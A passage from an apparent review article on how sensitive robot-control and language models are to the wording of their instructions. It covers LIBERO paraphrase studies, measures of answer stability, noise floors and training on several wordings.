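*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on rewritten instructions, including longer, chattier ones and ones that described objects indirectly. Success fell by 25.3 points on average, with losses ranging from 14.0 to 49.7. This was the second-smallest loss among seven kinds of change (moving the camera reduced success far more), so Fei and colleagues call the models largely insensitive to language. They considered good generalisation, keyword matching and disregard for the instruction as explanations.

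To distinguish robustness to wording from disregard for the instruction, the researchers first left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, did about as well as before on the Object suite, where the robot has to put a named grocery item in a basket. They then changed the target named in the instruction, for example from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, and success fell almost to zero. In the recordings they examined, the robot usually still went for the old target. Together these tests are good evidence of disregard for the instruction in such scenes. But their broader conclusion that almost all models ignore instructions goes too far, because OpenVLA lost 50 points when its instructions were rewritten, which couldn't happen if it ignored them.

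Li and colleagues' wrong-instruction test shows that the answer depends on both the model and the suite:

| Model and suite | Language share (%) | Effect of one paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 97 | −38.0 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 100 | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Goal | 100 | −10.4 |
| π0.5, Goal | 100 | −7.2 |
| π0.5, Object | 67 | +1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Object | 2 | no clear effect |

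On the Object suite, OpenVLA-OFT fetched the task's original target 96% of the time when told to fetch a different item. On Goal, the same kind of model never succeeded with a wrong instruction. Whether a model ignores language therefore depends on the suite. Across the 12 combinations of model and suite that Li and colleagues tested, paraphrases clearly reduced success only where the language share, the part of success that depended on the instruction, was high. A high share did not always lead to a large loss, however. On Goal, a paraphrase removed 48% of the success that depended on the instruction for OpenVLA, but only 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5, so the newer models did use the instruction there and handled most rewordings.

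The same check is useful after any attempt to make a model more robust, because training that rewards identical behaviour under many wordings could teach the model to ignore the instruction. This did not happen when Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on paraphrases. Its success rate with wrong instructions on the Spatial suite hardly changed, from 2.4% before the training to 2.8% after.

Even when a model doesn't need the instruction, the text can affect its performance. Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, translated LIBERO's instructions into nine languages. On Goal, OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.9% in English to between 6.4% and 15.2%. On Object, it stayed at 97.6% in French and 97.8% in Spanish but fell to 76.0% in Chinese and 73.2% in Arabic. The last two rates are well below the 96% that Li and colleagues measured with a wrong English instruction.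 The model apparently didn't need to be told which item to fetch, yet unfamiliar text interfered with its movements. A drop in success when the instruction is nonsense or in a foreign language is therefore weak evidence that a model was following the original instruction.

### Small rewordings with large effects

Where the instruction does matter, success can depend on a single word. *LIBERO-Para*, a benchmark by Kim and colleagues, uses only the Goal suite, so a model can't infer the task from the scene. Its 43 types of paraphrase vary the wording of the action and the object, separately and together, with about 100 examples of each type. All seven models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original instructions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the smallest drop, from 98.8% to 76.0%, and VLA-Adapter had the largest, from 98.2% to 46.3%.

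Training on more tasks made little difference. OpenVLA-OFT lost 33.2 points when trained on the Goal suite alone and 32.4 when trained on all four suites. Less direct requests lowered success further. Across instructions that kept or changed the object's name, the models averaged 82.7% success when the action was worded as in training, but only about 48% when the instruction was a question or a hint, such as "The stove is still off". A person might also take that sentence as a remark, so failing on it is more understandable than failing on "Turn on the cooktop", which is a direct command.

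Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, looked for the smallest wording changes that affect a model's success rate. They had a language model propose pairs of instructions that differed by one edit, then ran each instruction in simulation 72 times for π0 and 50 times for π0.5. π0.5 succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". It also succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" but only 6% of the time with the more ordinary "turn on the stove". The version of π0 tested had already been trained on rephrased instructions, yet removing "purple" from an instruction about an eggplant lowered its success rate from 69% to 8%, and changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" in another instruction raised it by 44 points.

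Because Watts and Cui searched for large differences, these examples don't show how a typical rewording affects the models. They tested 426 pairs for π0.5 and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance, though a gap between 100% and 2% over 50 runs is not. They also removed eight of the 23 significant sets of wordings for π0.5 because the less successful phrase might have described more than one object in the scene.

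Wording made more difference on familiar tasks than on new ones. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning, 44% of the pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 points, compared with 5% on other tasks, which is about what chance would produce. Convoluted wordings lowered success from 97% to 47% on familiar tasks but only from 52% to 48% on new ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the model attends to language only where it was trained to.

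That may be mostly right, but wording still had some effect on the new tasks. When the researchers searched for the best phrase for each task and retested it on different layouts, average success rose from 52% to 66%. They searched many more phrases than an ordinary paraphrase test would, so they could find rare wordings that helped even if most made no difference.

The measured drop also depends heavily on how researchers write their paraphrases. On the Goal suite, π0.5 lost nothing in *LIBERO-PRO*, 7.2 points in Li and colleagues' test and 26.2 points in *LIBERO-Para*. The copies of the model may differ slightly, but much of the gap more likely arises because Li and colleagues kept every object's name, while many *LIBERO-Para* paraphrases replace it. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), which tested a later group of models on *LIBERO-Para*, found success rates from 51.16% to 82.24%. It ranked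 the models differently on paraphrases than on visual changes, and it warns that any single score for language robustness would depend on the type of rewording.

### How one model can do both

A model trained on ten fixed instructions only has to tell them apart. It could do so from one noun, a combination of words, or the whole sentence. It will then seem insensitive to any change that leaves this clue intact, and fail when a rewording with the same meaning removes it. If the scene already identifies the task, the model may not need the instruction at all. The same training can therefore make a model ignore the instruction in one suite and be extremely sensitive to its wording in another.

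Kim and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why nouns matter so much. A robot at a table makes only a few kinds of movement, and most objects allow only one or two of them, so "stove" almost implies "turn on" and the verb adds little. Training data also tend to give each object a single name, so the model isn't trained to link "stove" with "cooktop" when choosing a movement.

Li and colleagues found that, on OpenVLA's own training demonstrations, the average loss for the correct action rose from 0.0002 with the training instruction to 2.68 with a paraphrase, even though the image and the correct movement were the same. The loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, so the model typically gave the correct action token a probability of more than 99.9% with the training instruction and about 7% with the paraphrase.

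A model can fail a paraphrased task without having lost the meaning of the instruction. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) compared the action a model produced for a paraphrase with its actions for all ten original Goal instructions in the same situation. The closest match belonged to the correct task 67.5% of the time for VLA-Adapter and 94.1% for π0.5, compared with 10% for random guessing. Yet VLA-Adapter completed only 46.8% of the paraphrased tasks. Apparently, an action can be closest to the one for the correct task and still not be accurate enough to succeed.

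Yin and Zhang then replaced the features that VLA-Adapter's language model had computed from a paraphrase with those from the original instruction, and success rose from 60% to 96%. They see this as proof that the correct task information had survived, but the replacement features contained that information themselves, so the swap would probably have worked even if the paraphrase's features had lost it. Another of their tests is more convincing because it doesn't supply the correct task information. Using eight of the ten tasks, they estimated how rewording typically shifts these features, then removed that shift from the paraphrases' features on the other two. Success rose from 55% to 90%, although this test covers only 20 episodes.

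Researchers still disagree about what goes wrong in most failures. Kim and colleagues compared the path of the robot's arm in each failed attempt with the average successful path, allowing for differences in speed. Between 79.5% and 95.5% of failures strayed further from that average than any successful attempt did, which they take to mean that the model misidentified the task. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) found that a robot given a synonym for a landmark still chose the right object but often failed to finish the task. As a control, it replaced the synonym with a made-up word to check that the choice depended on the synonym's meaning. A path can stray far from the average after the robot has chosen the right object, so a large deviation doesn't prove that the model misunderstood the request.

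Models that don't control a robot arm also have problems with nouns. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) tested small language models on household tasks in a text-only simulation. Replacing an object's name with a synonym lowered success far more than rewording the action, before and after the models had trained on the tasks. These models have no camera image to interpret and no arm to steer, so an inaccurate movement can't explain their failures. They may instead have trouble recognising that an object they have found is the one requested under a different name.

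## Stable accuracy and stable answers

A model can have the same accuracy under two prompts and still get different questions right. Suppose it answers 75 of 100 questions correctly, and 75 again after someone rewords the instruction. It may have repeated every answer, or it may have changed half of them, losing 25 correct answers and gaining 25 others.

### How many answers can change

Call the two accuracies $a$ and $b$. Two different answers to a question can't both be right, so every changed answer is wrong under at least one prompt. The first prompt gives a share $1-a$ of wrong answers and the second a share $1-b$. The share $F$ of questions whose answer changes therefore satisfies

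$$|a-b| \;\le\; F \;\le\; (1-a)+(1-b).$$

$F$ reaches the upper limit when no question is wrong under both prompts, so every changed answer is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. This is possible whenever $a+b$ is at least 1.

UniverSLU's test of option order fits this case. Arora and colleagues report only the average accuracy over two orders, but that is enough to calculate the limit on changed answers, which is the sum of the two error rates. Average accuracy was 99.7% on Fluent Speech Commands (FSC), so at most 0.6% of the answers changed. On Google Speech Commands, the limit is 1.8%. Both datasets are easy, but the results show that the answers themselves were stable.

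On the emotion dataset IEMOCAP, the average was 74.2%, so up to 51.6% of the answers could have changed. The true figure is probably far lower, because some clips are hard to classify whatever the prompt, and many errors should therefore occur under both orders. Even if errors under the two orders were independent, only about 38% of clips would switch between right and wrong. But the published average is not enough to narrow the range, either here or in the test on unseen wordings, where the limit is 52.6%.

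Large changes in answers do occur behind steady scores, as they did when López and colleagues reworded questions for newer audio models.

### Measures of stability

Researchers use several measures of stability, which can give very different impressions of the same model. Here are some invented answers from a model that hears five clips under four wordings:

| Clip | Correct answer | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
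|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | angry | angry | angry | angry | angry |
| 2 | happy | happy | neutral | happy | happy |
| 3 | sad | sad | sad | neutral | neutral |
| 4 | neutral | sad | neutral | neutral | sad |
| 5 | happy | angry | angry | angry | angry |
| Accuracy | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% |

Accuracy is the same under the first three wordings, but the answers under any two of them differ for two of the five clips. In the formulas below, $A_{ij}$ is the answer to item $i$ under prompt $j$, and $s_{ij}$ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are $n$ items and $k$ prompts, and $a_j$ is the accuracy under prompt $j$. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

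| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_j a_j$ | 55% |
| Spread | $\max_j a_j - \min_j a_j$ | 20 points |
| Worst case | $\min_j a_j$ | 40% |
| Flip rate between prompts $j$ and $l$ | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i [A_{ij} \neq A_{il}]$ | 37%, averaged over all pairs |
| Agreement with the commonest answer | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_c \frac{1}{k}\sum_j [A_{ij} = c]$ | 75% |
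| Correct under every prompt | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \min_j s_{ij}$ | 20% |
| Correct under at least one prompt | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$ | 80% |

Anyone can calculate the first three from published accuracies. The others require the answer to each item, which papers often leave out.

The model gets clip 5 wrong every time, but the flip rate and agreement both count this as perfect stability, which is a weakness of both measures. Measuring correctness under every prompt avoids this problem, but the score can fall but never rise as researchers add prompts, so a score from four wordings isn't comparable with one from twelve.

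*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) introduced a test of sensitivity to option order. The test puts each question to a model with its options in every possible order and measures how often the model gives its most common answer. With four options there are 24 orders, and a model that always picks "A" scores 25%, because each option comes first equally often. This 25% baseline doesn't apply to a test with only a few prompts. A model guessing at random among four options under four prompts would average 53%, because some guesses coincide.

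Measures of answer stability also work for questions with no correct answer, where accuracy has no meaning. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim et al., 2024) tested eight language models on what they would do in everyday situations, with options that reflected different personality traits. Paraphrasing the question changed 24.5% of answers in one part of the test and 16.8% in the other. A model's average trait score could stay the same even if many of its individual choices changed.

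In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared several of these measures on factual and mathematical questions. They graded 13 models on each original question and on paraphrases that had passed two automatic checks of meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all wordings. GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% on the original TruthfulQA questions and 52.7% when each question received its most common grade, yet the two grades differed for 16.5% of questions.

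Some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which the factual tests graded separately. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's grades differed for 21.8% of questions, but it was right on 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% by the most common grade. At most 15.9% of questions can therefore have switched between right and wrong, and the rest of the changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. These matter to users because a wrong answer is more likely to mislead them than a refusal, but they aren't evidence that the model lost a correct answer when the prompt was reworded.

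### Why averages barely move

When a new wording corrects about as many answers as it spoils, accuracy hardly changes, even if many answers switch between right and wrong, because the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two groups. Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers switch, each equally likely to go either way. The typical net change is about $\sqrt{200} \approx 14$ answers, or 1.4 percentage points. On a larger test with a fifth of the answers still switching, the typical change in accuracy would be smaller.

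Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, measured how much of a model's sensitivity averages out in this way. He trained four small and medium-sized Llama and Qwen models with several methods and tested them on 11 datasets, each with 5 to 15 wordings. For every dataset he calculated two gaps. The global span is the spread in the table above, the gap between the best and worst wording's average score. The local span is the gap between the best and worst score for each individual example, averaged over examples. He then took

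$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{global span}}{\text{local span}}.$$

If one wording is best for every example and another is worst for every example, the global and local spans are equal and $\rho$ is zero. In the invented example, the global span is 20 points and the local span is 60, so $\rho$ is 67%.

Across Sadrieh's datasets and models, the interaction of wording and example accounted by this measure for an average of 54% of the variability per example, so a comparison of average scores would miss most of it. The share was above 70% on ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, but only 15% on HellaSwag, where a few wordings gave poor results on nearly all examples. Choosing a better wording would therefore help on HellaSwag, but on ANLI it would mostly change which examples the model gets wrong.

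The 54% is a share of a gap between extremes, not of variance. In the invented example, the interaction's share would be 95% if calculated from variances, because the accuracies under the four wordings are so similar. ANLI counts as three of the 11 datasets, one for each round, and counting it once would lower the average to about 50%. Some of Sadrieh's wordings also ask for the answer in a different form, and he scored the text of the answers by word overlap, so a preference for certain answer formats may be part of the effect.

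Romanou and colleagues do split the variance. If $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{item}} + V_{\text{prompt}}.$$

The first part of the variance comes from some items being harder than others across all prompts, and the second from the model answering the same item correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. Romanou and colleagues found that the second part made up roughly half of the variance in most of the open models they tested, and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. These shares overstate the effect of rewording alone, because the prompt changes included typing errors and stray characters, which did far more damage than paraphrases. Romanou and colleagues also ran each prompt only once, so random differences between runs count as prompt effects, and they describe the second part as an upper bound.

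### Rankings that change with the wording

Changes that cancel out within one model can still affect a comparison between models, because each model gains and loses on different wordings. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, made the best-known early case for this. They had GPT-3.5 write more than 200 paraphrased instructions per task for 25 tasks, removed the faulty ones by hand, and tested up to 16 open models, including Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca, on the rest.

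To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every wording ranks the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the rankings diverge. With $m$ wordings and $n$ models, it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2\,n\,(n^2-1)}, \qquad S = (R_1-\bar{R})^2 + \dots + (R_n-\bar{R})^2,$$

where $R_i$ is the sum of model $i$'s ranks over all wordings and $\bar{R}$ is the average of these sums. On ten simple language tasks, such as finding a rhyme, $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54. On 15 harder reasoning tasks it was between 0.63 and 0.87. The largest T0 model ranked first on one of these tasks with one wording and ninth with another. Even one word could affect models in opposite ways. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's performance by an average of 28% and raised a larger one's by 46%.

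These cases are extreme because Mizrahi and colleagues looked for the pair of wordings that disagreed most, and 200 wordings form almost 20,000 pairs. They also used only 100 examples per wording, so a few changed answers could swap the ranks of two models with similar scores. The low values of $W$ are stronger evidence because $W$ is calculated from all the wordings.

More recently, Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, including swaps between models that were almost tied. The average rank correlation with the original order ranged from 0.63, after adding quotation marks or line breaks, to 0.91, after milder changes such as extra spaces around punctuation. Lunardi and colleagues reworded only the questions and saw almost no change in the ranking of 34 models. A ranking is probably reliable when the models'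 scores are far apart and the prompts differ little, but a lead of a point or two on a single prompt is little evidence that one model is better.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

On the reasoning tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. A prompt wording that led a model to write "The answer is yes" instead of "yes" would lower the model's score even though its answer meant the same thing.

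Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most reported sensitivity arises in this way. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates that varied in wording, label format and how they asked for a reply. They scored the answers with the usual automatic methods, then had another language model judge whether each written reply agreed with the correct answer.

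The largest differences were on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the automatic method compared the probabilities of the options. By that method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and may be a typo for 1.7.) Using the judge also raised the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models from 0.30 to 0.92. On mathematics problems, however, a judge wasn't necessary, because a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave equally stable results.

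Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, found a related problem in the wording of the options. They trained English and Spanish models on the same texts, translated for the Spanish models. When they scored the probability of each option's text, the smallest English model got 71.6% on easy science questions and its Spanish counterpart got 66.3%. When the models had to write their answers, the scores were 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers then gave each option several paraphrases and counted only the most probable one, which reduced the false gaps to below one point. This method compares what models know more fairly, but it doesn't measure how often a model fails on the other wordings.

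These studies make a strong case against using option probabilities to measure sensitivity to wording, but they don't show that the answers themselves are stable. Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to a sample of 50 questions per benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. The grade was the same under every template for 73% of questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

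These figures mean that more than a quarter of the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others, although Hua and colleagues take them as evidence that templates have minimal impact. Individual answers can change even when accuracy is stable. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge was about 90% with almost no variation, yet 14% of the sampled questions changed grade at least once. Twelve templates give a model many chances to slip, so the flip rate between any two must be lower. A grading mistake would also count as a change.

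Better scoring can therefore remove most of the variation in average accuracy and still leave many answers unstable. When a program reads the replies, as in Maiti and Chowdhury's JSON test, a wrong format is also a real failure.

### The noise floor

A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Researchers usually set the temperature, which controls random choice, to zero so that the model always picks the most probable token, but repeated runs can still differ. The flip rate between identical runs is the noise floor, and only flips above that rate count as an effect of wording or option order.

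Suppose a model gets a question right with probability $p$ under one wording and $q$ under another. A run with each wording gives one right and one wrong answer with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. For two runs with the same wording, the probability is $2p(1-p)$ or $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of these two from the first expression leaves

$$(p-q)^2,$$

which is zero exactly when the wording makes no difference. Without the subtraction, a question that the model answers by a near coin toss would seem highly sensitive to wording.

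Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models on 150 tasks that require the right call to an outside program. They repeated the original prompt ten times at temperature zero and then tried four trivial changes, such as removing extra spaces or adding a general instruction to use the tools. They report that the changes caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as repeated runs. But this compares the variation of single answers with the much smaller variation of average scores. Converting their figures to flips between right and wrong gives a more modest result:

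| Model | Accuracy across the four changes (%) | Flips between two identical runs (%) | Typical flips between two changed prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 71.5–73.3 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 81.7–81.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7–81.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

Changing the prompt clearly affected the smaller Llama model's answers and probably affected Gemini's. For the larger Llama model, the typical flip rate was no higher across prompts than between identical runs.

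The noise floor can be much higher in other settings. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks on websites. Repeating a run at temperature zero with a fixed random seed changed the outcome of 12.1 to 14.3% of tasks, while the average success rate moved by only 0.9 to 2.2 points. The outcomes changed partly because the websites changed between runs. Researchers who tested each wording only once on these tasks could easily mistake such changes for sensitivity to the prompt.

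Noise also differs between models. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), an average of 5.4% of results changed between two runs, but Gemini 3.7 Flash had no changes and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, about 11% of its questions. A noise floor set at the average would be too strict for Gemini and too lenient for DeepSeek.

In some cases, paraphrasing a prompt changes a model's scores far more than repeating the same prompt does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* reports ten repeated calls for each of 300 pairs of a robot video and an instruction. The models' scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 across repeated calls and 0.52 across paraphrases, so random variation explains very little of the instability across paraphrases.

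Two identical runs are too few to establish the floor for differences between runs. *Exact on Paper* (2026) compared three runs of the same model, restarting it each time, and found that of about 3,400 items, one pair of runs differed on 25 and another on 62. It recommends at least three runs, including some in which the server receives the same requests in a different order. For UniverSLU's emotion test, three runs under each of two option orders would produce about 7,400 short answers, a small job for a model of its size.

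## Training on several wordings

Training a model on several wordings of each task is the most direct way to make it less dependent on wording, and it helps small models considerably. Some researchers also penalise a model during training for treating equivalent instructions differently. In the most thorough comparison so far, adding these penalties rarely worked better than training on several wordings alone, and a large gap in performance remained between the best and worst wordings.

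### Drawing wordings at random

With one instruction per task, training minimises the average loss over examples. With several, a program draws the instruction at random, and training minimises an average over wordings as well:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{u \sim q(u \mid \text{task})}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x, u)\bigr].$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the correct answer, $u$ the wording and $q$ the source of the wordings. For FLAN, $q$ was a set of handwritten templates, and for UniverSLU it was ChatGPT. UniverSLU's trial used about 15 wordings per task, a small sample of the ways people might phrase a request.

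Because $y$ is the same for every wording, a model that fits all of them perfectly also gives them the same answer, even though the formula has no term that directly rewards agreement. A separate penalty for disagreement can help only where the fit is imperfect, or on wordings and tasks outside the training set.

*PAFT* (2025) also takes its wordings from a language model, but it picks one at random, trains on it for a fixed number of steps and then picks another. Training therefore covers several wordings in a single pass through the data.

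### Matching the output probabilities

After finding that unseen wordings lowered accuracy, Sun and colleagues tried to repair two of the models they had tested. They had GPT-4 paraphrase about 1,000 training instructions for each model. They then penalised the model for giving different output probabilities under a paraphrase and under the original. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the vocabulary is

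$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The researchers computed it at each token of the answer, multiplied it by 0.8 and added it to the ordinary loss.

They kept the model's own parameters fixed and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed before the instruction. These vectors work like extra tokens but don't correspond to words. For comparison, they also trained all the parameters, and tried both methods without the penalty.

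| Accuracy on BIG-bench (%) | Flan-T5 3B, seen wordings | Flan-T5 3B, unseen | Alpaca 7B, seen | Alpaca 7B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.1 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| All parameters, no penalty | 48.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| All parameters, with penalty | 47.7 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 42.8 |
| Soft prompt, no penalty | 55.9 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with penalty | 55.9 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

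The soft prompt with the penalty reduced the gap between seen and unseen wordings from 4.2 to 2.2 points for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Without the penalty, the soft prompt had almost no effect. Flan-T5 improved by about 4 points on yes-or-no tasks but by less than half a point on the other types.

Training all the parameters on paraphrases made Flan-T5 much worse, but this is weak evidence against training on several wordings. Both models had already finished their instruction tuning, and there was little additional data. The paper also gives a single learning rate for all versions, and a rate that suits training a soft prompt may be too high for training a whole model.

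Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, applied a similar penalty to voice assistants. Their method, PPCL, varies the user's request and not the task instruction. Given "wake me up at five am this week", the model has to name the intent (setting an alarm) and label the details, such as the time. The researchers replaced words with synonyms or similar-sounding words, or paraphrased the whole request. They then compared the output distributions $P$ and $Q$ for the two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

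$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q).$$

Suppose a model gives "happy" a probability of 0.9 and "sad" 0.1 under one wording, and 0.5 each under another. $M$ then gives "happy" 0.7 and "sad" 0.3, and the divergence is about 0.10, where the maximum is 0.69. Unlike the KL divergence, it doesn't depend on which wording comes first.

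The total loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary losses for both versions and this divergence. The ordinary losses are needed because a model that gives the same wrong answer to both versions has a divergence of zero. With paraphrases, the two answers may differ in length, so Qiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities over all the tokens in each answer before comparing them. This averaging ignores the order of the tokens.

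On average, PPCL recovered 59% of the performance lost to altered requests on intents and 69% on details. It also did better than adding altered requests to the training data, while using a tenth as many.

### Matching the internal representations

Another approach acts on the vectors inside the model. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, trained Alpaca to give similar vectors to the same example under different wordings. Their method, CoIN, takes the vector at the last token of the answer and measures similarity by cosine. It raises the similarity $s^+$ between an example and its reworded version and lowers the similarities $s_j^-$ to other examples:

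$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s_j^-/\tau}}.$$

The constant $\tau$ is 0.05, so small differences in similarity have a large effect on the loss. With one other example, similarities of $s^+ = 0.9$ and $s^- = 0.8$ give a loss of 0.13. Swapping the two similarities raises the loss to 2.13.

The other examples have the same instruction but a different input and answer. Yan and colleagues first tried examples from other tasks, but the model already kept these apart, so it learned little from them. With same-instruction examples, however, the contrastive term never compares two different instructions for the same input, so a model whose vectors ignored the instruction could still satisfy it. Only the ordinary loss would train such a model to use the instruction.

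Yan and colleagues tested new wordings on familiar tasks, as Arora and colleagues did with UniverSLU. On ten language-understanding datasets, Alpaca scored 52.0% with new wordings. Ordinary training on the same data raised this to 69.2%, and adding the contrastive term raised it to 71.1%. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, which also taught the model the tasks themselves. The contrastive term added 4.4 points when a program had replaced words in the instruction, but only 1.5 when the instruction was paraphrased in the style of speakers of six other languages.

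### Comparing the methods under equal conditions

The published gains of these methods aren't comparable because the methods were applied to different models and tested differently. In September 2026, Sadrieh and Štefánik compared several of the methods on the same data, training on 48 datasets and testing on 11 of other task types. They started from two sizes each of Llama and Qwen, all without instruction tuning. They trained all the parameters of the small models. For the two 8-billion-parameter models, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged.

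They also tested whether it matters how a program fills batches, the groups of examples that the model processes before each update. They tried four ways:

- **Single:** each dataset has one wording throughout.
- **Shuffled:** all wordings and examples are mixed at random.
- **All in one batch:** each example appears in a batch under every wording, which leaves room for fewer different examples.
- **One at a time:** every example in a batch has the same wording, and later batches use the others.

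The scores below range from 0 to 1 and measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. In each cell, the first number is the average over all wordings and the second is the score with the worst wording.

| Training method | Qwen3 0.6B | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
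| All in one batch | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| One at a time | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

The small models did clearly better when trained on several wordings than on one. Training on several wordings, one at a time, raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama's worst score from 0.210 to 0.363. The extra updates that come with several wordings explain only a small part of this gain, since five passes through the data with a single wording raised the score only to 0.242. The large Llama model benefited much less. Its average score barely changed, and its worst score fell under every method except CoIN.

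PPCL and CoIN rarely did better than a good method of filling batches. CoIN had the highest average on the large Qwen model, half a point above shuffling, and its worst score on the large Llama model was higher than any other method's. On the small models, both methods had lower worst scores than training on one wording at a time. Sadrieh and Štefánik tested only one method of each kind and didn't tune CoIN's settings, so tuning might improve its results somewhat.

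After training on a single wording, the gap between the best and worst wordings was 57% of the average score. Methods that trained on several wordings left gaps of about 40 to 47%, averaged over the four models, so they removed between a sixth and just under a third of the original gap.

Much of the improvement may come from the models learning to write the expected words under more wordings, rather than to choose the right option more often. When Sadrieh and Štefánik compared the probabilities of the options instead of judging the written answers, training on one wording at a time raised the small Llama model's worst accuracy by only 1.5 points, from 40.3% to 41.8%, and made no difference for the small Qwen model. The improvement still benefits users, since they see the written answer.

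Small differences between the methods are also uncertain. The statistical tests account for chance in the choice of test examples but not for differences between training runs. When the large Llama model was trained on one wording at a time, its validation score fluctuated by up to ten points during training. In a thesis submitted two months earlier, Sadrieh trained on fewer wordings and found shuffling the most accurate of the four methods on three of the four models. Either method is a reasonable choice.

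### Why the penalties add little

Sadrieh and Štefánik checked whether each penalty had changed what it was meant to change. CoIN did separate the vectors at the last token of the answer, where the similarity between wordings of one example exceeded the similarity between different examples by 0.74 to 0.79, compared with at most 0.063 for the other methods. Most of this advantage was absent at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to answer. This is probably because reworded versions of an example share an answer, while the contrasting examples have different ones. A model can then keep the penalty low by encoding the answer, without treating the wordings alike.

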